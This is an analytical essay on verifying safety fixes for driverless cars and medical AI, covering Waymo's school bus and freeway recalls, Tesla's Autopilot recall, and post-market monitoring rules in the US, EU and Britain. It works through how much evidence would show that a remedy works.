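Texas officials had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district wrote in a letter quoted by GovTech that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 20 incidents that school year as of early January.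 Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

One incident after the fix had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a five-lane road. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

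A person made this mistake, so the hotfix could have worked as intended without preventing it, and a replay of the earlier failures would not have revealed the problem. Waymo therefore has to show both that it removed the original fault and that its service as a whole, including remote staff, stops for school buses. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, so a comparison with people might make Waymo look good. But that would not reassure parents much, and the law requires every driver to stop.

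On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

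### How many school buses would settle it?

NHTSA's statement and Waymo's reply could both be true. Neither includes the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus, so neither is enough to calculate a failure rate.

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the fix had helped. The August software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, or about 18 million miles at two million a week. The fleet may have driven 57 million miles from then until the end of March, at an average of three million a week. If there were 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after it, the rate would have fallen by about half, from 0.56 to 0.26 per million miles. But halving the rate is a poor result for an update meant to end the behaviour, and NHTSA had good reason to ask what caused the remaining incidents.

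Waymo's reply would be more informative if it included the number of times its cars encountered school buses. Suppose the standard is at most one illegal pass per 2,000 encounters. The 3/n limit for miles without a death also applies to encounters, so Waymo would need about 6,000 encounters (3 × 2,000) without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet the standard. It would need about 9,500 encounters if there were one violation and about 12,600 if there were two.

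| Encounters without a violation | Violation rate that this rules out |
|---|---|
| 60 | Above 1 in 20 |
| 600 | Above 1 in 200 |
| 6,000 | Above 1 in 2,000 |
| 60,000 | Above 1 in 20,000 |

How long 6,000 encounters would take depends on how often the cars meet stopped school buses, which Waymo has not published. If one in ten of about 3,000 cars met one each school day, reaching 6,000 would take 20 school days. If one in a hundred did, it would take 200, which is more than a school year. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

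The standard may be too lenient for a fleet this size. With 300 encounters a day, one violation per 2,000 encounters would mean about 27 violations in a 180-day school year, more than Austin reported.

A period without citations is also weaker evidence than a period without violations, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and issues one. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing cars, but many buses don't. If one violation in five led to a citation, 6,000 encounters without a citation would rule out only violation rates above one in 400.

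The encounters also need to include the situation that caused the fault. The August software drove on when it classified the car as being in the way. If that situation arises in one encounter in ten, 6,000 encounters contain only 600 useful tests of the fix. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 200 in that situation. Engineers can add more tests through replay and simulation.

Waymo's own logs could supply most of these numbers, but they would omit any bus that the car failed to recognise. A school district could check the numbers independently by comparing when and where its buses stopped with Waymo's records of where its cars were.

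### Freeway construction zones

Waymo changed how its cars deal with closed freeway lanes three times in 2026, and each time more cars drove into closures afterwards.

| What happened | Waymo's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| In April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled planned closures | On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
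| The May incidents | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software | There were eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| The October and November incidents | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes | On 9 November, three more cars entered closed lanes |

The April and May incidents looked similar but had different causes. In Phoenix in April, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area in May, they either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A measure aimed at planned ramp closures could therefore succeed without preventing the May incidents.

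The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to the amended NHTSA filing of 2 July, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help. It started installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

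The incidents listed in the November recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. If there were none before then, reviewers in September would have found no incidents and might well have concluded that the remedy had worked. The cars may have met few closures over the summer, or later software or wider use of freeways may have brought the problem back. These explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing how many closures the cars approached.

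The November update failed much sooner. Three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after the update, according to the recall filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. A few incidents can show within days that a fix is inadequate, but showing that it works can take thousands of encounters.

California's restriction on freeway driving took effect on 11 November. In the following week, Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. The other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.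 Waymo had finished installing the fix for that problem on 6 November.

Reports of these recalls give different numbers of vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes one report of 3,871, but that number is from the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for November, a figure that includes the sixth generation. Waymo's interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways until it has a permanent one.

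The California DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. A useful standard would specify how many closures the cars must approach without entering one, as well as the changes to the software. To rule out a rate above one entry per 500 closures, Waymo would need about 1,500 approaches without an entry. If a car meets a closure every 2,000 freeway miles, 1,500 approaches would take about three million miles.

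Collecting all those miles with driverless cars would put construction workers at risk to find out whether the cars were safe. Waymo could gather some of the evidence in simulation, on a closed track with real cones and signs, and in shadow mode while a person drives. It could then return in stages, perhaps with a safety driver at first and on roads without planned work. KQED reports that the restriction covers testing as well as ordinary operation, so some road tests may have to happen in other states.

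### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA had questioned a software remedy before, for Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

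In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query into Tesla's Autopilot update because cars with the update had crashed and the agency's first tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. By May, Tesla had reported 20 crashes of cars with the update. We can't tell from that number whether the update worked unless we also know how far those cars had driven on Autopilot. Twenty crashes would be strong evidence of an improvement if the old crash rate would have produced 40 over the same distance, but no sign of one if it would have produced 20.

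The agency's staff also compared the warnings drivers received before and after the update and reported that they could not find a difference. Such a comparison can't show how many crashes a remedy prevents, but it can quickly show whether the remedy changed what it was supposed to change.

Tesla's remedy is harder to verify than Waymo's because it has to change what drivers do. A replay can show that a warning appears, but not whether the driver looks up. Drivers may also respond well to a new warning in its first week and ignore it a month later, so Tesla would have to measure their attention over time. Waymo owns its cars and took 12 days to install the school bus fix in all of them. Tesla also depends on what owners do with the settings.

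### Checking a recalibrated medical model

A hospital can often correct a medical model's probabilities without retraining it. For Kopanitsa's ward deterioration model, whose calibration slope fell to 0.71, one remedy is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by 0.71:

corrected log-odds = 0.71 × original log-odds

The correction turns a prediction of 90% into about 83% and a prediction of 10% into about 17%. If the average risk is also wrong, the hospital can add a constant. Neither change affects the AUC, so to check that the correction worked, the hospital has to compare predicted risks with outcomes in patients whose records it did not use to calculate it. If the model predicts 100 events among these patients, chance can easily move the actual number by 20, so the comparison can detect only fairly large errors. With 400 predicted events, it can detect an error of about 10%.

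In the London trial of Google's mammography AI, the threshold based on 2016 data proved too low in shadow mode. Kelly and colleagues raised it and tested the system again on new patients, and the recall rate fell at both screening services. Replaying images from 2016 could not have shown that the old threshold no longer suited the patients and images of 2023.

At one of them, though, the system would still have recalled nearly twice as many women as the first human reader. A hospital can check the recall rate quickly, since a sample of 500 women is enough to estimate a rate of about 7% to within about two percentage points.

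Checking that a higher threshold doesn't miss too many cancers takes much longer. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer, those 500 women include only about four cases. A reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity needs 138 cases, which would mean screening about 17,000 women. Some cancers that both the AI and the radiologists miss will also be found only when symptoms appear or at the next screening, which in the UK is usually three years later.

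## What must makers do after release, and who checks them?

In the United States, no general rule requires the vendor of a medical AI tool to recheck its accuracy once the tool is on sale. European law comes closer to requiring this, but it leaves the measuring mostly to the maker. For driverless cars, the duties depend on the country and, in the United States, on the state.

Only some of the documents in this field are law. FDA guidance consists of recommendations, and a company may use a different approach that meets the legal requirements. Requests for comment and discussion papers impose no obligations.

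### The rules for medical AI

The table shows the binding rules for medical devices in general, including AI, as of late 2026. A notified body is a private organisation that an EU government authorises to certify devices. The equivalent in Great Britain is an approved body. Device classes run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa.

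| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The maker, mainly through complaints and incidents | The maker, under a written surveillance plan | The maker, under a written surveillance plan |
| What the maker reports | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Serious incidents and worrying trends | Serious incidents and worrying trends |
| Regular safety report | Only for the few devices with full approval | Yearly for classes IIb and III, at least every two years for IIa | Yearly for classes IIb and III, at least every two years for IIa |
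| Who audits | FDA inspectors, on a schedule based on risk | A notified body, at least yearly, with an unannounced visit at least every five years | An approved body, periodically |
| What the regulator can do | Order a surveillance study or a recall | Restrict, withdraw or recall the device | Restrict, withdraw or recall the device |

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, most of them through clearance. Their makers have to run a quality system and report adverse events, but a quality system doesn't necessarily include collecting newly labelled data. The FDA can order surveillance studies for some devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences, but it has to do so device by device.

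Few makers seem to plan surveillance after release voluntarily. The review that Dolin and colleagues cite found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. It relied on the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices, which may have left out some makers' plans. But even if the true share were three times as high, most of the tools would have had no plan.

### Changes agreed in advance

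Under US law, a maker that significantly changes a medical device after authorisation normally has to apply again, which could discourage the regular retraining that some models need. In December 2022 Congress wrote an exception into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its intended changes in the original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make them later without a new application.

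According to FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects. The December 2024 version gives a hypothetical example of intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The software's plan allows the maker to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

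If the retrained model passes those tests, the maker can release it but must update the labelling and tell users. If the maker finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it must submit a new application, because the plan contained neither the claim nor a way to test it.

If the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points, the maker has to show that the new version's true sensitivity is above 87%. The test result has to be higher than that, especially if the test is small. In a test on 1,000 episodes of instability, the new version would have to catch about 887. In a test on 100 episodes, it would have to catch 92, which is a higher rate than the original's 90%.

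Each update is also compared with the original version rather than the most recent one. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost two points could lower sensitivity from 90% to 70% without any of them breaking the rule.

The maker also has to follow the agreed method. In another example from FDA, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but checks the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it has to apply again. If a company could choose its reference standard after seeing the results, it could probably find one that its new model passes.

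A change control plan covers changes that the maker makes, so it would not have helped in Grampian, where the mammography machines changed and Mia stayed the same. The law lets the FDA require notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan, but the guidance treats wider monitoring as optional. It includes the question of whether the maker has a plan to monitor real-world performance and, "if not, why is it not necessary?"

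### What the FDA is considering

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which methods hospitals and companies already used at scale, how they defined a decline in performance, and what should trigger further evaluation. The consultation closed on 1 December 2025 and changed no rules.

Congress has also ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. In January 2025 the agency issued separate draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, including monitoring. In April 2026 the head of its device centre said she planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive.

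The next consultation, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, came out in August 2026. The FDA says the discussion paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't address whether its ideas would need new legislation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring under consideration:

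- The maker would periodically repeat the tests that the device passed before release.
- Clinicians would review samples of its real outputs.
- Someone would watch for drift or a loss of performance.

Another question in the paper is what should happen when the developer of an underlying language model changes it. The device maker may not have chosen the update or even know about it. For changes in general, the options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA permission beforehand.

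The most important question in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is whether the agency should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a device and one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

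A hypothetical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations shows the risk of the trade. A test on 3,000 cases would produce about 15 dangerous answers, so the developer would almost certainly find the problem, but a test on 300 cases would have a 22% chance of producing none. If the FDA accepted the smaller test and 1,000 patients a day used the chatbot, about five a day would get dangerous advice. Clinicians who checked 50 random conversations a day would need four days, on average, to find the first case, and by then about 20 patients would have received dangerous advice.

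Limiting the release would reduce the harm. With 100 patients a day and the same 50 checks, the clinicians would still need about four days, but the device would have given only two dangerous answers by then. The trade seems reasonable for a device that starts small and can be switched off quickly by its maker, provided reviewers can recognise a dangerous answer. It's much harder to justify for one that reaches thousands of patients in its first week.

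The FDA may be unwilling to rely on data collected after release. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that earlier guidance already allowed such data to settle some open questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority.

Comments closed on 19 October, and more than 500 had come in, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Binding rules are probably a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the process with that for AI devices in general, where a 2019 discussion paper led to key guidance only years later. But the first change control plans appeared in 2020, two years before Congress authorised them, so the FDA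 may set its policy on generative AI case by case before writing it down.

The FDA has taken a more practical step by contracting ECRI to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. ECRI's chief executive gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals when he announced the contract, according to Health Data Management. The contract doesn't oblige makers or hospitals to do anything.

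### Europe and Britain

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents that aren't individually serious, if the rise could change the balance of benefits and risks. Makers must specify in advance in their surveillance plans how they will detect such a rise, so the regulation requires something close to a control chart.

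This is a good rule, but its usefulness depends on what the maker counts. If the maker of a bleed detector counts complaints, the chart will leave out every missed bleed that staff blamed on a busy night rather than on the software. The maker also sets the baseline and the alarm limit. A notified body can object to a poor choice, but its yearly audit mainly checks whether the maker has followed its own procedures, and auditors don't normally retest the software on new scans.

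EU certificates for medical devices last at most five years, somewhat like the expiring licences that Morley and colleagues suggest. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act adds a more direct duty for makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include most medical AI that needs a notified body. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They can do this as part of the surveillance they already carry out under the device rules. Hospitals must monitor the system in use, following the maker's instructions, and tell the maker about risks they find. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

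None of this applies to medical devices yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would take medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements. A company planning its monitoring today therefore has to follow the device rules and can't be sure that Article 72 will ever apply to it in its present form.

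Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025, when regulations on surveillance after release came into force. Much like the EU's rules, they require a surveillance plan, regular safety reports and trend reports. They cover all medical devices and contain little that is specific to AI.

Proposals specific to AI are at an earlier stage. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, set up a national commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025 to recommend a new framework in 2026. Its call for evidence, which closed in February, covered how to keep patients safe as AI systems change and how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals.

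### The rules for driverless cars

Driving regulators disagree about whether a car needs permission at all.

| | Permission before use | What the company reports | Who checks | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | None, because the maker certifies its own vehicles | Crashes and safety defects | NHTSA, when it suspects a defect | Order a recall, impose fines |
| California | A permit for testing and another for deployment | Crashes, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking | The DMV, from the company's safety case and data | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
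| UN Regulation 157 | Approval of the vehicle type by a national authority | Critical incidents | The authority, or a technical service acting for it | Withdraw the approval |
| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (not yet fully in force) | Authorisation of the vehicle, and a licensed operator if nobody in it is responsible for driving | Information that regulations will specify | The government and its inspectors | Impose fines, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

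In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards for things such as brakes and airbags. No federal standard sets how well an automated driving system has to drive, so a company can put a new version on the road without asking NHTSA. The agency acts mainly when something goes wrong. A company must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect, but reaching that decision can take much longer. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus fault in October 2025, and its Safety Board decided on a recall in December.

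In California, a company needs a separate DMV permit for each stage: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deploying its cars. To charge passengers, it also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. The DMV can limit where, when or how a fleet drives without banning it, as it did when it limited Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026.

With a permit system, the regulator can restrict a company without waiting for injuries or a finished investigation. During NHTSA's query into the school bus fix, by contrast, Waymo's cars kept driving. But California also depends largely on the company's own data, and its permit covers only California, so a Waymo in Austin runs under Texas's rules.

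Most European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, in which a government authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's supervision. The maker has to monitor incidents after sale, report critical ones to the authority and arrange periodic independent audits of its internal processes. The approving authority also examines those processes, including how the company learns about faults, as well as how a test car drives.

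In January 2026, a UN working group approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving and sent it to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft combines an audit of the maker's safety management, an assessment of its safety case, and continued monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road. Under the usual UN timetable, it could not take effect before early 2027. The United States isn't part of the UN type-approval agreement, so a parallel text for countries where makers certify their own vehicles would affect American companies only if NHTSA wrote it into US rules.

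Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but the government doesn't plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027. The Act requires the government itself to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road and to compare the results with published safety principles. No other law in the table puts this duty so plainly on the state. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. It will also be a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which is roughly what Cruise did in the United States.

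But the Act's standard will be hard to apply, because authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and nobody publishes a crash rate for such drivers. Waymo and IIHS compare driverless cars with the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. An evaluator could leave out crashes involving alcohol, speeding or phones, but would also have to leave out the miles those drivers covered, and police records don't include that mileage.

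The EU AI Act's Article 72 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law.

### Who should do the monitoring?

The FDA's 2025 request drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and doctors want makers to monitor their own products, makers oppose new general requirements, and patients want stronger reporting and more openness from everyone.

The American Hospital Association wrote that the risk of bias, drift and invented output makes evaluation after deployment necessary. It wants the FDA to require makers to do this evaluation, ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk, because vendors often don't reveal how their models work and rural hospitals may have nobody to evaluate them. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to take responsibility. In October 2026 provider groups made the same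 case about generative AI, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

AdvaMed, which represents device makers, says existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association would reserve special monitoring for special cases. It argues that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and may not need such monitoring.

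The two sides agree on some points but disagree about whether today's rules already do enough. The AHA also wants the FDA to build on existing rules and concentrate on high-risk devices, according to 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment. The AHA suggests that a detailed monitoring plan could help a maker get clearance faster.

The evidence contradicts the makers on this point. Lenz explains that under the quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but performance can drift without one. Kopanitsa's four systems lost calibration although nobody had altered them, and Mia's recall rate tripled because of software on another company's machines. Locking a model removes one source of error, but a locked model can't adapt when the conditions around it change.

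Hospitals can't leave monitoring entirely to vendors, however, because hospitals hold the patient outcomes needed to measure accuracy. A vendor may know how many alerts its tool raised at each site, but it usually can't see the biopsy results or whether a patient came back three days later. If the law required vendors to measure accuracy, hospitals would still have to supply the outcomes, and somebody would have to pay for the staff time and protect patients' privacy.

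Pooling data would greatly reduce the number of confirmed cases needed. If 500 hospitals each had to estimate a bleed detector's sensitivity to within five percentage points, they would need about 69,000 confirmed bleeds in total (500 × 138). A vendor or registry could instead collect 20 from each hospital, 10,000 in all. That would give a very precise overall figure and would usually still detect a severe local failure. If a hospital's miss rate had risen from 10% to 40%, an alarm set at six or more misses out of 20 would go off 87% of the time. If all 500 hospitals still had a 10% miss rate, about six would get a false alarm, which is few enough to investigate.

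If the law made makers responsible for these studies, they would presumably raise their prices, so hospitals would still bear part of the cost. But each hospital would pay a share of one large study instead of running its own, and a rural hospital would get the same protection as Stanford. This seems the best argument for putting the main duty on makers, with a smaller duty on hospitals to report outcomes and local changes such as a new scanner. Article 72 divides the work roughly this way.

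The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is mainly concerned with who sets the tests. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports rigorous evaluation but wants the FDA to develop the standards with industry, clinicians and standards bodies. It also wants tests of specific tasks instead of a general "competency". Task-specific tests are sensible for a tool with one job, but a chatbot that answers any question doesn't have a fixed list of tasks.

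Patient advocates describe what patients experience, which the other groups mostly leave out. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient-rights non-profit, wrote that patients experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. Such harms rarely reach the FDA because they aren't serious injuries, but they aren't hard to count. A breast-screening service, for example, already records how many women it calls back and how many of them turn out to be healthy. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked for patients to be told when AI is used in their care and when a model is updated.

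### Can makers check themselves?

Makers know their software best and often have the only complete logs. They also have a reason to look for faults early, since a recall or a lawsuit costs more than a fix. They are the only realistic choice for daily monitoring, because an outside auditor can't watch Waymo's fleet hour by hour.

But makers also choose what to measure and report, and several have done so in their own favour. Epic judged its first sepsis model against billing codes, and Cruise's first report to NHTSA didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Even an honest company can miss a problem if it doesn't measure it.

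An auditor hired by the maker isn't necessarily independent. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. According to a 2017 European Court of Justice judgment, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, although they had to react to signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced visits.

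An auditor who only reads an AI company's monitoring reports may miss problems that testing the product would reveal. An auditor of a bleed detector should choose the hospitals and the cases, get fresh labels from doctors who haven't seen the tool's output, and be free to publish the result. Makers choose their notified body and can switch to a competitor, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A regulator or a hospital registry could instead choose the auditor and charge makers a fee.

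Some proposals would give outside reviewers a role, but none is a binding requirement. In a discussion paper, the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks, maintain test sets or judge outputs. RAPS describes a suggested public-private national review board that could certify generative AI for clinical use and withdraw the certificate. For cars, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in January 2025 in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety processes.

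The Paragon Health Institute proposes targeted surveillance and suggests periodically revalidating systems on existing test data as a cheaper check. This would catch a bad update or a change in an underlying language model, but it would not have caught Mia's problem, because old images don't show the effects of new software on the imaging machine.

The main objections to independent audits are cost, delay and confidentiality. As an example of delay, the IIHS crash count came out a year and a half after the period it covered. Companies worry about revealing trade secrets, and hospitals worry about exposing patients' records. These are reasons to audit a sample rather than everything.

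A small audit can reveal a lot about how complete a company's own data are. Suppose an auditor collects 60 driverless car crashes from police and insurance records and looks for each one in the company's reports. If all 60 are there, the same 3/n limit used for miles without a death would rule out an omission rate above one in 20. The audit can only check crashes that somebody else recorded, so it can't show whether the company left out events such as a near miss on an empty street.
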